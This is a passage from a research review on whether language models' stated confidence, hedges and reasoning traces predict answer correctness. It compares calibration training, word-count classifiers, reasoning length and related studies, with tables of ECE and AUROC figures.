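A combined reward can also be misleading for long answers that contain many claims. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) found that its calibration reward improved mostly because the model made more correct claims, not because its confidence matched correctness better. This can't explain the original HotpotQA result, where accuracy was almost the same with and without RLCR. For models that work with images as well as text, *VL-Calibration* (2026) found that RLCR was the strongest of the earlier methods it tested.

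Jenane and colleagues came closest to removing the first flaw in Appendix G. Their model first answers the question. In a separate step, it receives the question and its answer, reasons about its uncertainty, and expresses it as a number. Training affects only the second step, so the answers don't change. The researchers compared a Brier reward with a reward for matching a target based on how much repeated answers to the question varied.

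| Training | Trivia and search questions: ECE | AUROC | Grade-school mathematics: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, but with reasoning before the number | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Brier reward | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Target from repeated answers | 0.07 | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.67 |

With the answers held fixed, training greatly improved discrimination on familiar kinds of questions and somewhat improved it on mathematics, which the model had not trained on. The choice of reward affected calibration far more than ranking. Jenane and colleagues expect that rewarding the confidence number will also encourage useful reasoning, but their scores measure only the number. Lee and Lee also evaluate how reliable the reasoning itself is, which is a different question from whether an uncertainty analysis helps a separate reader predict correctness. Nobody seems to have replicated the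 classifier comparison in Appendix G yet.

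## Do expressed doubts in ordinary reasoning text mark wrong answers?

Models express doubt somewhat more often when they are wrong than when they are right, but many wrong answers show no doubt and many right ones do. This evidence comes from general-purpose models that were not specially trained to analyse their uncertainty, unlike the RLCR models whose outputs Damani and colleagues gave to classifiers. The general-purpose models express doubt through ordinary hedges and hesitations, such as "maybe", "I'm not sure" or "wait".

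### Counting words in a self-assessment

A crude classifier can sometimes predict correctness from a model's reasoning text better than the model's own verdict does. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked models, before they attempted a problem, whether they could solve it. Each model reasoned about the question and then replied yes or no. They repeated this 20 times, with random variation in the output, for two models on SQuAD, a set of general-knowledge questions, and for one model on each of the other benchmarks. They used the share of yes replies as the model's confidence.

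Their classifier was a logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability. It used 21 features of the self-assessment. Some counted hedges, self-corrections and phrases such as "not sure", while others were unrelated to doubt, such as the number of words, digits and question marks. Another 19 features described the question, including its length, its reading level and whether it contained mathematical notation. Moran and Whiting trained a separate classifier for each model and benchmark on answers marked right or wrong, and tested it on questions not used in training. The table gives AUROCs.

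| Benchmark | Model | Model's yes-rate | Question only | Question and self-assessment | Question and answer attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.474 | 0.662 | 0.788 | 0.766 |
| MathBench | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.634 | 0.703 | 0.756 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.635 | 0.706 | 0.657 |
| SciCode | Llama 3.1-70B | 0.590 | 0.543 | 0.539 | 0.858 |
| OmniMath | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.564 | 0.619 | 0.754 |
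| SQuAD | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.536 | 0.657 | 0.582 |
| SQuAD | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.502 | 0.683 | 0.579 |

The classifier that read the self-assessment did better than the yes-rate on legal tasks, school-competition mathematics (MathBench) and MMLU-Pro exam questions. It did worse on scientific programming (SciCode) and olympiad mathematics (OmniMath). On SQuAD, it did worse with GPT-4o and slightly better with Claude 3 Haiku, though the small lead could be noise because SQuAD supplied only 1,000 questions. On SciCode and OmniMath, the text of the model's later attempt to answer was far more informative, but those figures aren't a fair comparison with the yes-rate because that text did not exist when the model made its judgement.

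Surface features of the question explain much of the classifier's success. On MathBench and MMLU-Pro, these features alone predicted correctness as well as 20 self-assessments did. On LegalBench, they account for about three fifths of the classifier's lead over the yes-rate. LegalBench combines many legal tasks of varying difficulty, so features such as length and format may predict correctness by revealing which task a question belongs to. The yes-rate was also easy to beat there because it was slightly worse than chance.

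The self-assessment's contribution is the classifier's gain over the question-only column, which ranges from about zero on SciCode to 0.18 on SQuAD with GPT-4o. Even with that 0.18 gain, the classifier predicted correctness less well than the yes-rate, so a text can add a good deal to the question and still be a worse guide than the model's own verdict. The opposite can happen too. The comparison doesn't show whether the text would improve a prediction that already used the yes-rate, because no classifier received both.

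Text features other than doubt also mattered. When Moran and Whiting combined all three kinds of text, the length of the self-assessment had the largest single weight, and longer ones predicted wrong answers on every benchmark. A list of 25 words that earlier work had linked to errors, such as "stuck" and "guess", also contributed consistently. Moran and Whiting don't name that work, but a likely source is *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains* (Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues, 2025), which reports that words of uncertainty were more informative than words of confidence, so errors were easier to predict than correct answers. The same study found that the length of a trace predicted correctness on Omni-MATH, where about 70% of answers were right, but not on the much harder Humanity's Last Exam, where about 9% were.

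Classifiers trained on one benchmark mostly did not work on others, which suggests that words like "maybe" and "stuck" do not signal error in general. Classifiers using only features of the self-assessment reached AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.77 on the benchmark they were trained on. Transfer between the two mathematics benchmarks gave 0.64 and 0.68. A classifier trained on SQuAD reached 0.67 on LegalBench, but one trained on LegalBench reached only 0.51 on SQuAD, and the remaining combinations were also close to chance. Using such a classifier therefore requires answers from the same kind of task that are already marked right or wrong.

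Moran and Whiting made the classifier weak on purpose and treat its results as a lower bound on what the text contains. Counting words misses a lot. The leap-year analysis at the start identifies the exact fault in the answer without a single "maybe" or "might", and a word counter would register little beyond a negation and some first-person pronouns. Word counting would also give the same score to a doubt about the decisive step and a doubt about a detail that doesn't affect the answer.

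### Words of doubt and words about the subject

A classifier that learns which words predict correctness can do better, though those words may have little to do with uncertainty. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet label what teachers were doing in transcripts of mathematics lessons. The six labels included "Restating" (repeating a student's words) and "Pressing for Reasoning" (asking for a justification). Each model also wrote a short explanation of its label. The researchers then trained classifiers on the words of 24,190 explanations to predict whether each label matched the one human experts gave.

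The best classifier was right on 81.1% of 6,110 explanations from other lessons. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases it finds, was 0.83. Judging from the published figures, about 54% of the test cases were positive, so always predicting "positive" would be right 54% of the time and have an F1 of about 0.70. The classifier did considerably better than this baseline, but its F1 of 0.83 is less impressive than it might seem on its own.

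When the model applied the label "Restating", the words "verbatim" and "repeats" in its explanation were associated with a correct label, and "clarify" and "rephrase" with an error. None of these words expresses doubt. A teacher who rephrases a student's remark isn't restating it, so the model has described the scene accurately and then applied the wrong label. A classifier can learn to spot such contradictions, so the explanation is useful evidence of whether the label's definition was met, but not of the model's uncertainty.

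The explanation's words also reveal which label the model chose. A classifier could do fairly well just by learning that some labels are usually right and others usually wrong, and the study has no baseline that uses only the label. The researchers also trained a separate classifier for each label, which removes this shortcut. F1 was 0.86 for "Pressing for Accuracy" and 0.78 for "Restating", but only 0.48 for "Pressing for Reasoning" and 0.46 for "Getting Students to Relate". These scores are hard to compare because F1 tends to be higher where positives are common.

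Ahtisham and colleagues also counted words in standard categories and found more tentative words, such as "might" and "could", in explanations of wrong labels. They take this as a sign that models put their uncertainty into words, but counting words can't separate a doubt about the answer from a doubt that the answer describes. In their own example, an incorrect explanation from Gemini describes a teacher rewording a student's point that a measurement "might not be the whole volume" of a floating object. The "might" is part of the student's idea about volume. Similarly, "thinking" was a marker of error for "Pressing for Reasoning", but in their example it refers to the students' thinking.

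*Can You Trust What I Think?* (Xu, 2026) avoided some of this ambiguity by having a language model judge how certain each sentence of a trace sounded. The traces came from DeepSeek-trained models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters writing short biographies. Xu split the biographies and the factual parts of the traces into single claims, checked these against Wikipedia, and matched each claim in a biography to the trace sentences that supported it. Claims that sounded more certain were more often true, but only in models with at least 8 billion parameters.

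Xu also trained a 0.5-billion-parameter classifier to predict whether a claim was true. It did best when given the claim and the matching sentences from the trace. Unlike the RLCR experiment in Appendix G, this comparison changes only whether the classifier sees the reasoning. But the paper is a three-page preliminary report with no accuracy figures, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The matching sentences may also have helped by supplying context about the claim rather than by expressing doubt. When the models that wrote the biographies checked their own claims, they were more easily misled when they saw the full trace than when they saw only the claim.

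### From a difference in averages to a single answer

The hedges in a model's final answer matter most to ordinary users, who rarely train classifiers. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models and had people code the wording of the replies. The models hedged, with phrases such as "I think" or "might", in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, since the odds of a hedge were 2.45 times as high for wrong answers (95% interval 1.53 to 3.93) after accounting for differences between questions and between language models.

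Even so, 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge, and the AUROC was 0.56. To see how a clear difference in averages can give such a poor ranking, imagine drawing 100 pairs of one wrong and one right answer at random. In about 22 pairs, only the wrong answer has a hedge. In about 8, only the right answer has one. In the other 70, either both have a hedge or, far more often, neither does, and the hedges don't help tell them apart. Counting ties as one half gives (22 + 35) / 100 = 0.57. (The published 0.56 uses three levels of wording instead of two.) For any sign that is either present or absent, the calculation reduces to

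AUROC = ½ + ½ × (share of wrong answers with the sign − share of right answers with it)

A gap of 13.6 percentage points therefore raises AUROC only about 0.07 above chance. For an AUROC of 0.75, hedges would have to be 50 percentage points more common in wrong answers than in right ones. A larger study would measure the 13.6-point gap more precisely but would not make hedges more useful for judging an individual answer.

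In the same data, hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2% of the time, compared with about 44% for all answers. A user therefore has a fairly good reason to check a hedged answer, but gets almost no reassurance from the absence of a hedge. The study's percentages imply that about 200 of the roughly 1,170 attempted answers had a hedge. Someone who checked only those would look at 17% of the answers and find 25% of the errors.

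Sadi and colleagues wrote a second version of each question with its subject removed, which gave the models an obvious reason for doubt in half of the prompts. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became a question about the tribe of "this chief". The models asked for clarification or declined to answer these versions about a third of the time. When they answered anyway, their error rate was 52.0%, compared with 39.1% on the full questions. Yet they hedged wrong answers only slightly more often (27.3% against 22.3%), a difference that could be due to chance. In only 27 of 471 answers, the models mentioned that something was missing or said which subject they had assumed. Users could have used that information to decide what to check.

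Some features of the study may make hedging look less informative than it is. The researchers requested concise answers, which discourages hedging, and switched off extended reasoning or set it to the minimum. They also grouped weak hedges such as "likely" with plain statements. A finer scale might better separate right answers from wrong ones.

*"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a much longer scale. The researchers gathered 115 expressions of probability, from "impossible" to "definite", with the numbers people attach to them, and prompted models to use such expressions while answering. Scores based on the human numbers predicted correctness better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. In the eighth, GPT-4o on grade-school mathematics, the AUROC was below 0.5, so more confident wording tended to go with wrong answers. The researchers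 found that models and people attach different levels of certainty to the same words, and they proposed learning each model's numbers from answers marked right or wrong.

### Doubt in reasoning traces, labelled by a model that knew the answer

Reasoning traces contain far more doubt than final answers do. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, labelled 15,282 traces from 15 small open-weight models, about half of them trained to reason at length. One of their labels marks any expression of doubt, ambiguity or confusion. In text-only tasks, the share of traces with this label was:

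| Models | Correct traces with doubt | Incorrect traces with doubt | AUROC implied by the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to reason at length | 34.9% | 49.7% | 0.57 |
| Comparison models | 4.7% | 11.9% | 0.54 |
| All | 20.1% | 30.8% | 0.55 |

These values are close to the one for hedges in final answers, even though the tasks, models and texts differed. Expressed doubt predicted errors somewhat better for seven frontier models on GPQA-Diamond's science questions. The models were right 51.5% of the time when their visible response expressed doubt and 74.6% of the time when it didn't, which works out to an AUROC of about 0.62.

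Nyandwi and colleagues contrast doubt with what they call confidence calibration, meaning that the certainty in a trace matches the strength of its reasoning. GPT-4o assigned this label after receiving the question, the correct answer and the full trace, so it could see whether each answer was right. Text-only traces with the label were correct 99.6% of the time, and those without it 20.0% of the time, but this gap may reflect GPT-4o's access to the correct answers.

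The labels suggest that knowing whether each answer was right affected GPT-4o's judgments. A trace that is hesitant because its reasoning is weak should count as well calibrated whether or not its answer is right. In models trained to reason at length, about half of the incorrect traces expressed doubt, but GPT-4o labeled only 1.0% of all their incorrect traces well calibrated. It seems to have rarely used that label once it knew the answer was wrong. Nyandwi and colleagues point out that the label was also rare on lucky guesses, where the answer is right but the reasoning is flawed. This shows that the label depends on more than whether the final answer is right, but GPT-4o also knew the answer when it identified the lucky guesses. A reader who doesn't know the answer could not reproduce these labels, so the 99.6% isn't evidence that the text predicts correctness.

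Three other models agreed with GPT-4o fairly well about calibration, but this doesn't remove the concern, because judges who work from the same information can share a bias. In Sadi and colleagues' own data, two human raters agreed on 92.5% of the answers they both scored for correctness, yet both were wrongly counting requests for clarification as errors. A later audit changed 247 labels.

The doubt label is less vulnerable to this problem because phrases such as "I'm not sure" appear explicitly in the text. If knowing the answer influenced the label, GPT-4o probably marked doubt more often in traces it knew were wrong. The real AUROCs would then be even lower than those in the table.

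Doubt that leads to a correction may have the opposite meaning from doubt that the model leaves unresolved. Traces in which a model revised an earlier step were correct 71.3% of the time, against 58.9% for the others. A classifier that treats "wait" and "I'm confused" as the same kind of hesitation would mix a sign of recovery with a sign of trouble. Some specific doubts were also associated with correct answers. GPT-4o gave a separate label, for recognizing missing information, to 56.7% of correct traces but only 4.6% of incorrect ones. A trace could earn this label by noting that a passage doesn't mention something, which can solve the problem in reading-comprehension tasks. However, this label is open to the same bias as the calibration label, and the judges agreed on it less.

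### Difficulty, length and the mix of models

Hard questions can make a model both hesitate and fail, without the hesitation revealing anything about a particular attempt. In this invented example, a model expresses doubt in 10% of its answers to easy questions and 50% of its answers to hard ones, regardless of whether the answer is right:

| Questions | Correct | Wrong | Correct with doubt | Wrong with doubt |
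|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 90 | 10 | 9 (10%) | 1 (10%) |
| 100 hard | 40 | 60 | 20 (50%) | 30 (50%) |
| All 200 | 130 | 70 | 29 (22%) | 31 (44%) |

Doubt has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 within the easy questions and within the hard questions. Across all 200 questions, its AUROC is 0.61, which is higher than most of the real results above.

Comparing several attempts at the same question can remove this effect. Nyandwi and colleagues sampled eight traces for each of 250 mathematics problems from two versions of Qwen3-4B, then took the problems where only some traces expressed doubt. For the version trained to reason at length, accuracy was practically the same with and without doubt (a difference of 0.6 percentage points, 95% interval −2.1 to 3.4). For the standard version, traces with doubt were 9.4 points less accurate (interval 2.8 to 16.8). Doubt therefore seems to have risen with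 the difficulty of the problem in the reasoning version, while in the standard version it also gave some indication of which attempts were wrong. Both results come from one small model family and one kind of task.

Doubt that only reflects a question's difficulty can still help someone reviewing answers to a mixed set of questions decide which to check first. But the question alone might be just as informative, as it was for the question-only classifiers on MathBench and MMLU-Pro. Such doubt would not help in choosing between two different answers to the same question.

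Length can produce a similar effect. Longer traces have more chances to contain "maybe", and models often write more when a problem is hard or an approach has failed. But length doesn't seem to explain everything in the study by Nyandwi and colleagues. When they grouped traces by the complexity of the response, those with doubt were less accurate in every group, and grouping by word count gave consistent results. Moran and Whiting show separate results for hedge count and response length in two cases, Gemini on LegalBench and GPT-4o on SQuAD, which are too few to tell how the two measures compare in general.

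Pooling results from different models can also understate the association between doubt and wrong answers. On tasks with images, accuracy was 30.2 points lower when models trained to reason at length expressed doubt, and 24.8 points lower when the other models did. When Nyandwi and colleagues pooled the two groups, the difference was only 16.1 points, because the models trained to reason at length expressed doubt much more often and were also more accurate. A user who sees answers from several models would have to learn how often each one expresses doubt.

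How often a model expresses doubt also depends on its instructions. When Nyandwi and colleagues told the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B to express doubt at every step, the share of traces with doubt on 500 mathematics problems rose from 55.0% to 97.6%, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 80.2%. With doubt in nearly every trace, its presence could predict wrong answers with an AUROC of at most about 0.52, even if every trace without doubt were correct.

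## Does longer reasoning make the confidence a model states more accurate?

A few hundred tokens of reasoning can make a model's stated confidence much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Reasoning beyond that helps less reliably and can raise the model's confidence in wrong answers. An outside reader can learn little about whether an answer is correct from the hedges and hesitations in a trace, but the trace may still help the model, which can draw on all of that text when it chooses a confidence number.

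### Forced reasoning on 270 questions

Podolak and Verma tested this on one model, the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, with 270 questions that included fact retrieval and mathematics. By default, the model answered and then stated its confidence, and it was regularly overconfident. They then forced it to reason at increasing length before answering. The AUROC of its stated confidence rose from 0.56 with no reasoning to 0.80 with a few hundred tokens, and to 0.851 with about 3,400.

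The model's stated confidence also became more accurate on the fact questions alone, where reasoning did not make the answers themselves more accurate. The improvement there can't be a by-product of better answers, as it could be in mathematics, where a model that reasons gets different answers.

The sample is only 270 answers, but the first rise in AUROC, from 0.56 to 0.80, is too large to be noise. If half the answers were correct, the 95% interval would be about ±0.07 at 0.56 and ±0.05 at 0.80. The later rise from 0.80 to 0.851 took roughly fifteen times as many tokens and is much less certain.

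Podolak and Verma also compared stated confidence with semantic entropy, which was reliable even where the model's immediate confidence was not. They suspected that semantic entropy had an unfair advantage, since sampling many answers takes far more computation than writing one number. They therefore had the model reason for about 220 tokens before stating its confidence, so that both methods used a similar number of tokens. Stated confidence then became useful too.

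Using the same number of tokens for both methods makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't show that the tokens serve the same purpose in each. Repeated sampling shows how the model spreads probability over different answers. In a reasoning trace, the model may do something similar by listing candidate answers, but it can also recall a related fact or check a date.

### A second model reads the trace

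Podolak and Verma's explanation is that the model's stated confidence summarises the alternatives it has written down. If one trace names a single painter and another switches between three, a reader who knows nothing about art could still give the first answer 90% and the second 40%. On this view, the model does much the same with its own trace and has no hidden confidence estimate to draw on. Without a trace, it has nothing to summarise, so its stated confidence barely predicts whether its answer is correct.

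The reader experiment described earlier supports this view, because GPT-4o-mini's scores, based only on DeepSeek's traces, predicted correctness almost as well as DeepSeek's own confidence did. With 270 questions, the 0.01 gap in AUROC could easily be due to chance. But the two models still disagreed about many individual questions, and the correlation between the reader's scores and DeepSeek's confidence was only 0.57. That is higher than the correlation of about 0.34 expected if the two scores predicted correctness this well but had nothing else in common, assuming bell-shaped scores and equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

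The reader also had a different task. It predicted which answer DeepSeek would give from a list of options, and its score was its uncertainty about that prediction, not a judgment of whether DeepSeek was right. The researchers added the correct answer to the list, which could leak information about whether DeepSeek was right. This would create an extra option only when DeepSeek had never considered the correct answer and was therefore wrong. A reader that gave every option some probability would look less certain in those cases because of the extra option.

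GPT-4o-mini may also have been able to answer some of the questions itself. In that case, a trace heading towards a false answer could lower its confidence in that answer even if the trace showed no hesitation. Giving it the question and the options without the trace would show how often it could answer correctly on its own.

A perfect reader experiment could show that the trace contains enough information to produce an equally good score, but it couldn't show that DeepSeek has no internal record of its uncertainty, because DeepSeek might reach its own score in another way. The semantic entropy result also suggests that the model had information its stated confidence didn't reflect, since the probabilities behind its repeated answers contained information about correctness when its immediate confidence contained almost none. That evidence fits a weaker conclusion, that the model can't report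 its uncertainty well until it has written something. The abstract of Podolak and Verma's published workshop version still claims that confidence is trustworthy only after exploration, but doesn't mention the reader.

### Removing the alternatives from a trace

Editing the trace and checking whether the confidence changes tests the summary explanation more directly. Yoon, Kim and colleagues did this in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025), using R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, apparently the same model that Podolak and Verma used. They took its traces for 1,000 questions from each of two fact datasets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA. They then removed one component at a time and had the model state its confidence again. GPT-4.1 removed the hedges from one version and the alternatives and backtracking from another. They also tested traces without the "confidence reasoning", a final passage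 where the model assesses how sure it is.

| What the model had written | TriviaQA: ECE | TriviaQA: AUROC | NonambigQA: ECE | NonambigQA: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Trace without confidence reasoning | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Trace without hedges | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Trace without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
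| No trace | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

The first and last rows replicate Podolak and Verma's main finding on a larger sample. Reasoning raised AUROC by 0.09 on TriviaQA and 0.13 on NonambigQA, while accuracy rose by about three points on each. These AUROC gains are at most about half the original gain of 0.24.

Removing the alternatives from the reasoning trace left the model about as poorly calibrated as it was with no trace at all, as the summary explanation predicts. Its ability to rank answers declined much less. About half of the AUROC gain from reasoning remained on TriviaQA, and more than four fifths remained on NonambigQA. Reasoning towards a single answer therefore still helped the model tell its right answers from its wrong ones, which is hard to explain if confidence only summarises the alternatives.

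Yoon and colleagues conclude that exploring alternatives matters most and that explicit reasoning about confidence matters little, which is true of calibration. On NonambigQA, removing the confidence reasoning lowered AUROC slightly more than removing the exploration of alternatives did (0.718 against 0.728), although this difference is well within the noise. The small effect of confidence reasoning agrees with the RLCR ablation, where writing an uncertainty analysis also helped only a little.

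Removing hedges made the model more overconfident but, oddly, better at ranking its answers. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to the model using almost only two confidence values on TriviaQA, 95% and 65%. Using fewer values can't raise AUROC by itself, because merging values that were in the right order creates ties and lowers it. The edits must have changed which answers received the lower value. GPT-4.1 may have been able to answer many of the questions and, when editing, left the correct traces sounding firmer than the wrong ones. The researchers checked 100 examples of each kind of edit and found that over 90% met their requirements, but a subtle difference in tone would be easy to miss. The same risk applies to the traces with alternatives removed.

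*Don't Miss the Forest for the Trees* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025) tested the role of alternatives by prompting models to spread probability over all the possible answers, with a "none of the above" option for open questions. Compared with asking for a single confidence, this lowered GPT-4.1's ECE from 0.564 to 0.290 and raised its AUROC from 0.551 to 0.656 on MedXpertQA, a set of difficult medical questions. The method used more tokens, but a longer and more detailed prompt that didn't ask for a distribution did not produce the same gains.

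Some of the improvement in ECE probably comes from requiring the probabilities to add up to 100%. This tends to lower the probability given to the top answer, which by itself helps an overconfident model. But lowering every confidence by a similar amount wouldn't improve the ranking, so the gain in AUROC suggests that considering the alternatives helped GPT-4.1 identify which answers to doubt. On the same questions, the small model Qwen3-4B's AUROC rose only from 0.548 to 0.564, although its ECE fell by 0.34.

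### Reasoning models and standard models

Training a model to reason at length also tends to make the confidence it states more accurate. Yoon and colleagues compared six such models with standard versions built on the same base models, using six datasets. The reasoning models did better on all three of ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 comparisons. However, the published tables give identical results on every dataset and measure for two of the six, QwQ and Qwen3 in its thinking mode, probably because one set was copied by mistake. There may therefore be only 30 independent comparisons.

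The way a model reasons seems to matter more than how it was trained. Yoon and colleagues gave three standard models three examples of slow, self-questioning reasoning to imitate. AUROC on TriviaQA rose by between 0.07 and 0.17, while accuracy changed by at most two points. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning did not have this effect. The researchers also cut reasoning traces off at ten-percent intervals and asked for a confidence at each cut. The reasoning models' calibration improved steadily as they saw more of the trace. The standard models showed no consistent improvement, and on NonambigQA their Brier scores were best before they had written anything.

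These benefits shrink or disappear when a model knows few of the answers. Yoon and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues both tested the standard model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and its reasoning counterpart, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, on factual questions. The first two rows below are from Yoon and colleagues, and the last two are from Zeng and colleagues. The two studies used different prompts, but both models could reason step by step in every case.

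| Dataset | Accuracy: standard | Accuracy: reasoning | ECE: standard | ECE: reasoning | AUROC: standard | AUROC: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 71.8% | 72.7% | 0.129 | 0.042 | 0.769 | 0.782 |
| NonambigQA | 51.7% | 49.1% | 0.297 | 0.195 | 0.720 | 0.749 |
| FreshQA | 35.2% | 36.3% | 0.438 | 0.483 | 0.732 | 0.769 |
| SimpleQA | 5.3% | 7.3% | 0.623 | 0.702 | 0.615 | 0.611 |

The reasoning model was better calibrated on the two easier datasets and worse on the two harder ones. Its advantage in AUROC never exceeded 0.04. The earlier experiments found large gains because they compared answers with a trace to answers without one, whereas here the standard model also produced a trace. The difference in AUROC was much larger on reasoning tasks. On competition mathematics, Zeng and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.695 for the standard model and 0.813 for the reasoning model, but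 accuracy also rose from 10% to 66%, so the two models got very different problems wrong.

The figures for SimpleQA and FreshQA also leave out how often each model declined to answer, which is a useful sign of doubt. The standard model declined 2,492 questions across the two datasets, while the reasoning model declined only 76. When the reasoning model answered questions that the standard model had declined, it was right 3.7% of the time, and its ECE of 0.717 on these questions implies an average confidence of about 75%. The standard model's declining was therefore an accurate warning that an answer would probably be wrong. Reasoning training doesn't inevitably make models decline less, since Zeng and colleagues cite earlier work in which OpenAI's o1 declined more questions than GPT-4o did.

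### When extra reasoning makes a model surer of a mistake

Models write more on harder questions, so an experiment has to vary the amount of reasoning on the same question to show what extra reasoning does, rather than compare long and short traces from different questions. On science questions, Zeng and colleagues found that longer traces had lower accuracy and lower confidence, while calibration barely changed up to about 10,000 tokens.

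Yoon and colleagues lengthened finished reasoning traces by adding the word "Wait" at the end, which made the models continue. Calibration did not reliably improve. Podolak and Verma's largest gain came from giving a model its first few hundred tokens of reasoning, whereas the models in Yoon's study had already reasoned until they stopped on their own. This difference may explain why the two results seem to conflict.

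In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini on five datasets with low, medium and high reasoning budgets. On average, more reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration. On GPQA, accuracy rose by 10.8 points and expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 5.5 points. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only slightly and ECE got worse, possibly because a model can't recover a fact it never learned by reasoning longer, but can come up with more arguments for a guess.

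The clearest sign of this comes from questions that the models got wrong at every reasoning budget. Because every answer was wrong, ECE on these questions equals the average confidence. Going from low to high reasoning raised it by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude.

That is a problem for anyone who takes the number literally, but it doesn't show that confidence became less useful for finding errors. If confidence in correct answers rose by 10 points over the same range, the gap in confidence between correct and incorrect answers would have widened. Mei and colleagues measured calibration but not AUROC, so their results don't show whether confidence became less useful in this way. Choosing questions that a model always gets wrong also leaves out every case in which extra reasoning corrected the answer.

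They also tried a second round of reasoning that was entirely about uncertainty. A fresh copy of the model received the first reasoning trace and stated a new confidence in the original answer, which it could not change. A neutral request to reconsider made calibration slightly worse on average, while a request to look for flaws improved it for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The request to look for flaws made Claude's calibration worse, and the share of its answers with confidence between 90% and 95% nearly doubled.

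The gains may be weak evidence that the models found real flaws, because an instruction to be critical can lower every confidence by a similar amount, and this alone reduces the ECE of an overconfident model. Zeng and colleagues also got mixed results from asking for confidence in a separate turn. This raised DeepSeek-R1's ECE on SimpleQA from 0.324 to 0.551, but on competition mathematics it lowered the ECE of Skywork-32B, another reasoning model, from 0.183 to 0.076.

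Mei and colleagues tested four models released between December 2024 and February 2025, and the strongest models are now far more capable. Newer models can still be overconfident, as GPT-5.6-sol was in a test of AI agents, but that test doesn't show how the model's confidence would change with a different reasoning budget.

### Training the number, and training the doubts

Training a model to state its confidence can also change how it reasons. In *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, Jang, Choi and colleagues trained models on confidence labels alone, with no examples of self-checking. The models still began to write longer responses and check their work when their confidence was low, and to write shorter responses when it was high. If this holds generally, readers could infer a model's confidence from the length and style of its response, even if they ignored its stated doubts.

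Training can also teach a model to predict how much its answers would vary, without sampling them repeatedly. When Jenane and colleagues rewarded their model for stating uncertainty that matched a target based on that variation, the rank correlation between the two rose from 0.17 to 0.67. Training on correctness with a Brier reward brought it to 0.52, although that reward didn't use the target. The model still wrote its reasoning first, so this doesn't show whether it needed to list alternatives to make the prediction.

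Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained models to signal doubt in two ways. In one, the model stated a confidence p after its answer and received a reward of 2p − p² if the answer was correct and −p² if it was wrong. This is equivalent to the RLCR reward, since 1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p², and it had a similar effect. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy hardly changed, at 35.8%. Giving every answer 35.8% confidence would have given a Brier score of 0.230, so the trained confidence contained information about individual answers.

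In the other, the model wrote a special marker during its reasoning whenever it was unsure of a fact. The reward depended on the final answer and on whether the marker appeared:

| Final answer | Reward without marker | Reward with marker |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Wrong | −2.0 | 0 |

If the answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is 7p − 2 without the marker and 3.5p with it, so using the marker gives the higher expected reward when p is below about 57%. A further penalty discourages the model from using it more than twice. Unlike a confidence number, the marker can show which step is in doubt, and it appears early enough for another system to look up the missing fact before the model answers.

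After training, the share of wrong answers with a marker rose from 38.0% to 58.7%, averaged over six datasets. Accuracy also rose, from 17.7% to 28.5%, but probably more because of formatting than knowledge. The researchers graded only the final answer line, which the untrained model completed in 58.9% of responses and the trained model in almost all. Among responses with an answer line, accuracy was about 30% before training and 29% after. Many of the untrained model's "wrong" answers must have been unfinished, so the two marker rates were measured on rather different kinds of failure.

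A high rate of markers on wrong answers is also useless if markers are just as common on right answers. Both rates can be calculated from a separate comparison in which Guo and colleagues combined the trained marker with a probe that determined whether to act on the doubt.

| Signal | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Implied AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, prompted to use the marker | 44% | 5% | 0.70 |
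| Probe on the untrained model | 86% | 28% | 0.79 |
| Trained marker combined with a probe | 88% | 25% | 0.82 |

Prompting alone produced a marker that rarely appeared on right answers but missed more than half of the wrong ones. The trained system caught twice as many errors but also flagged five times as many correct answers. The untrained and trained models gave different answers, so the AUROCs are only roughly comparable. Still, a probe on the untrained model did almost as well as the trained system, which suggests much of the information about correctness was available before the model learned to express it.

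## Does the self-report add anything to signals obtained without asking?

A model's stated confidence sometimes improves predictions of correctness that already use other signals, but in many tests it adds little or nothing. Those other signals, such as token probabilities, probes and agreement between repeated answers, don't require asking the model how sure it is. Nearly all the tests use confidence stated as a number, so they provide little evidence about what doubts expressed in writing would add.

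### Measuring what a report adds

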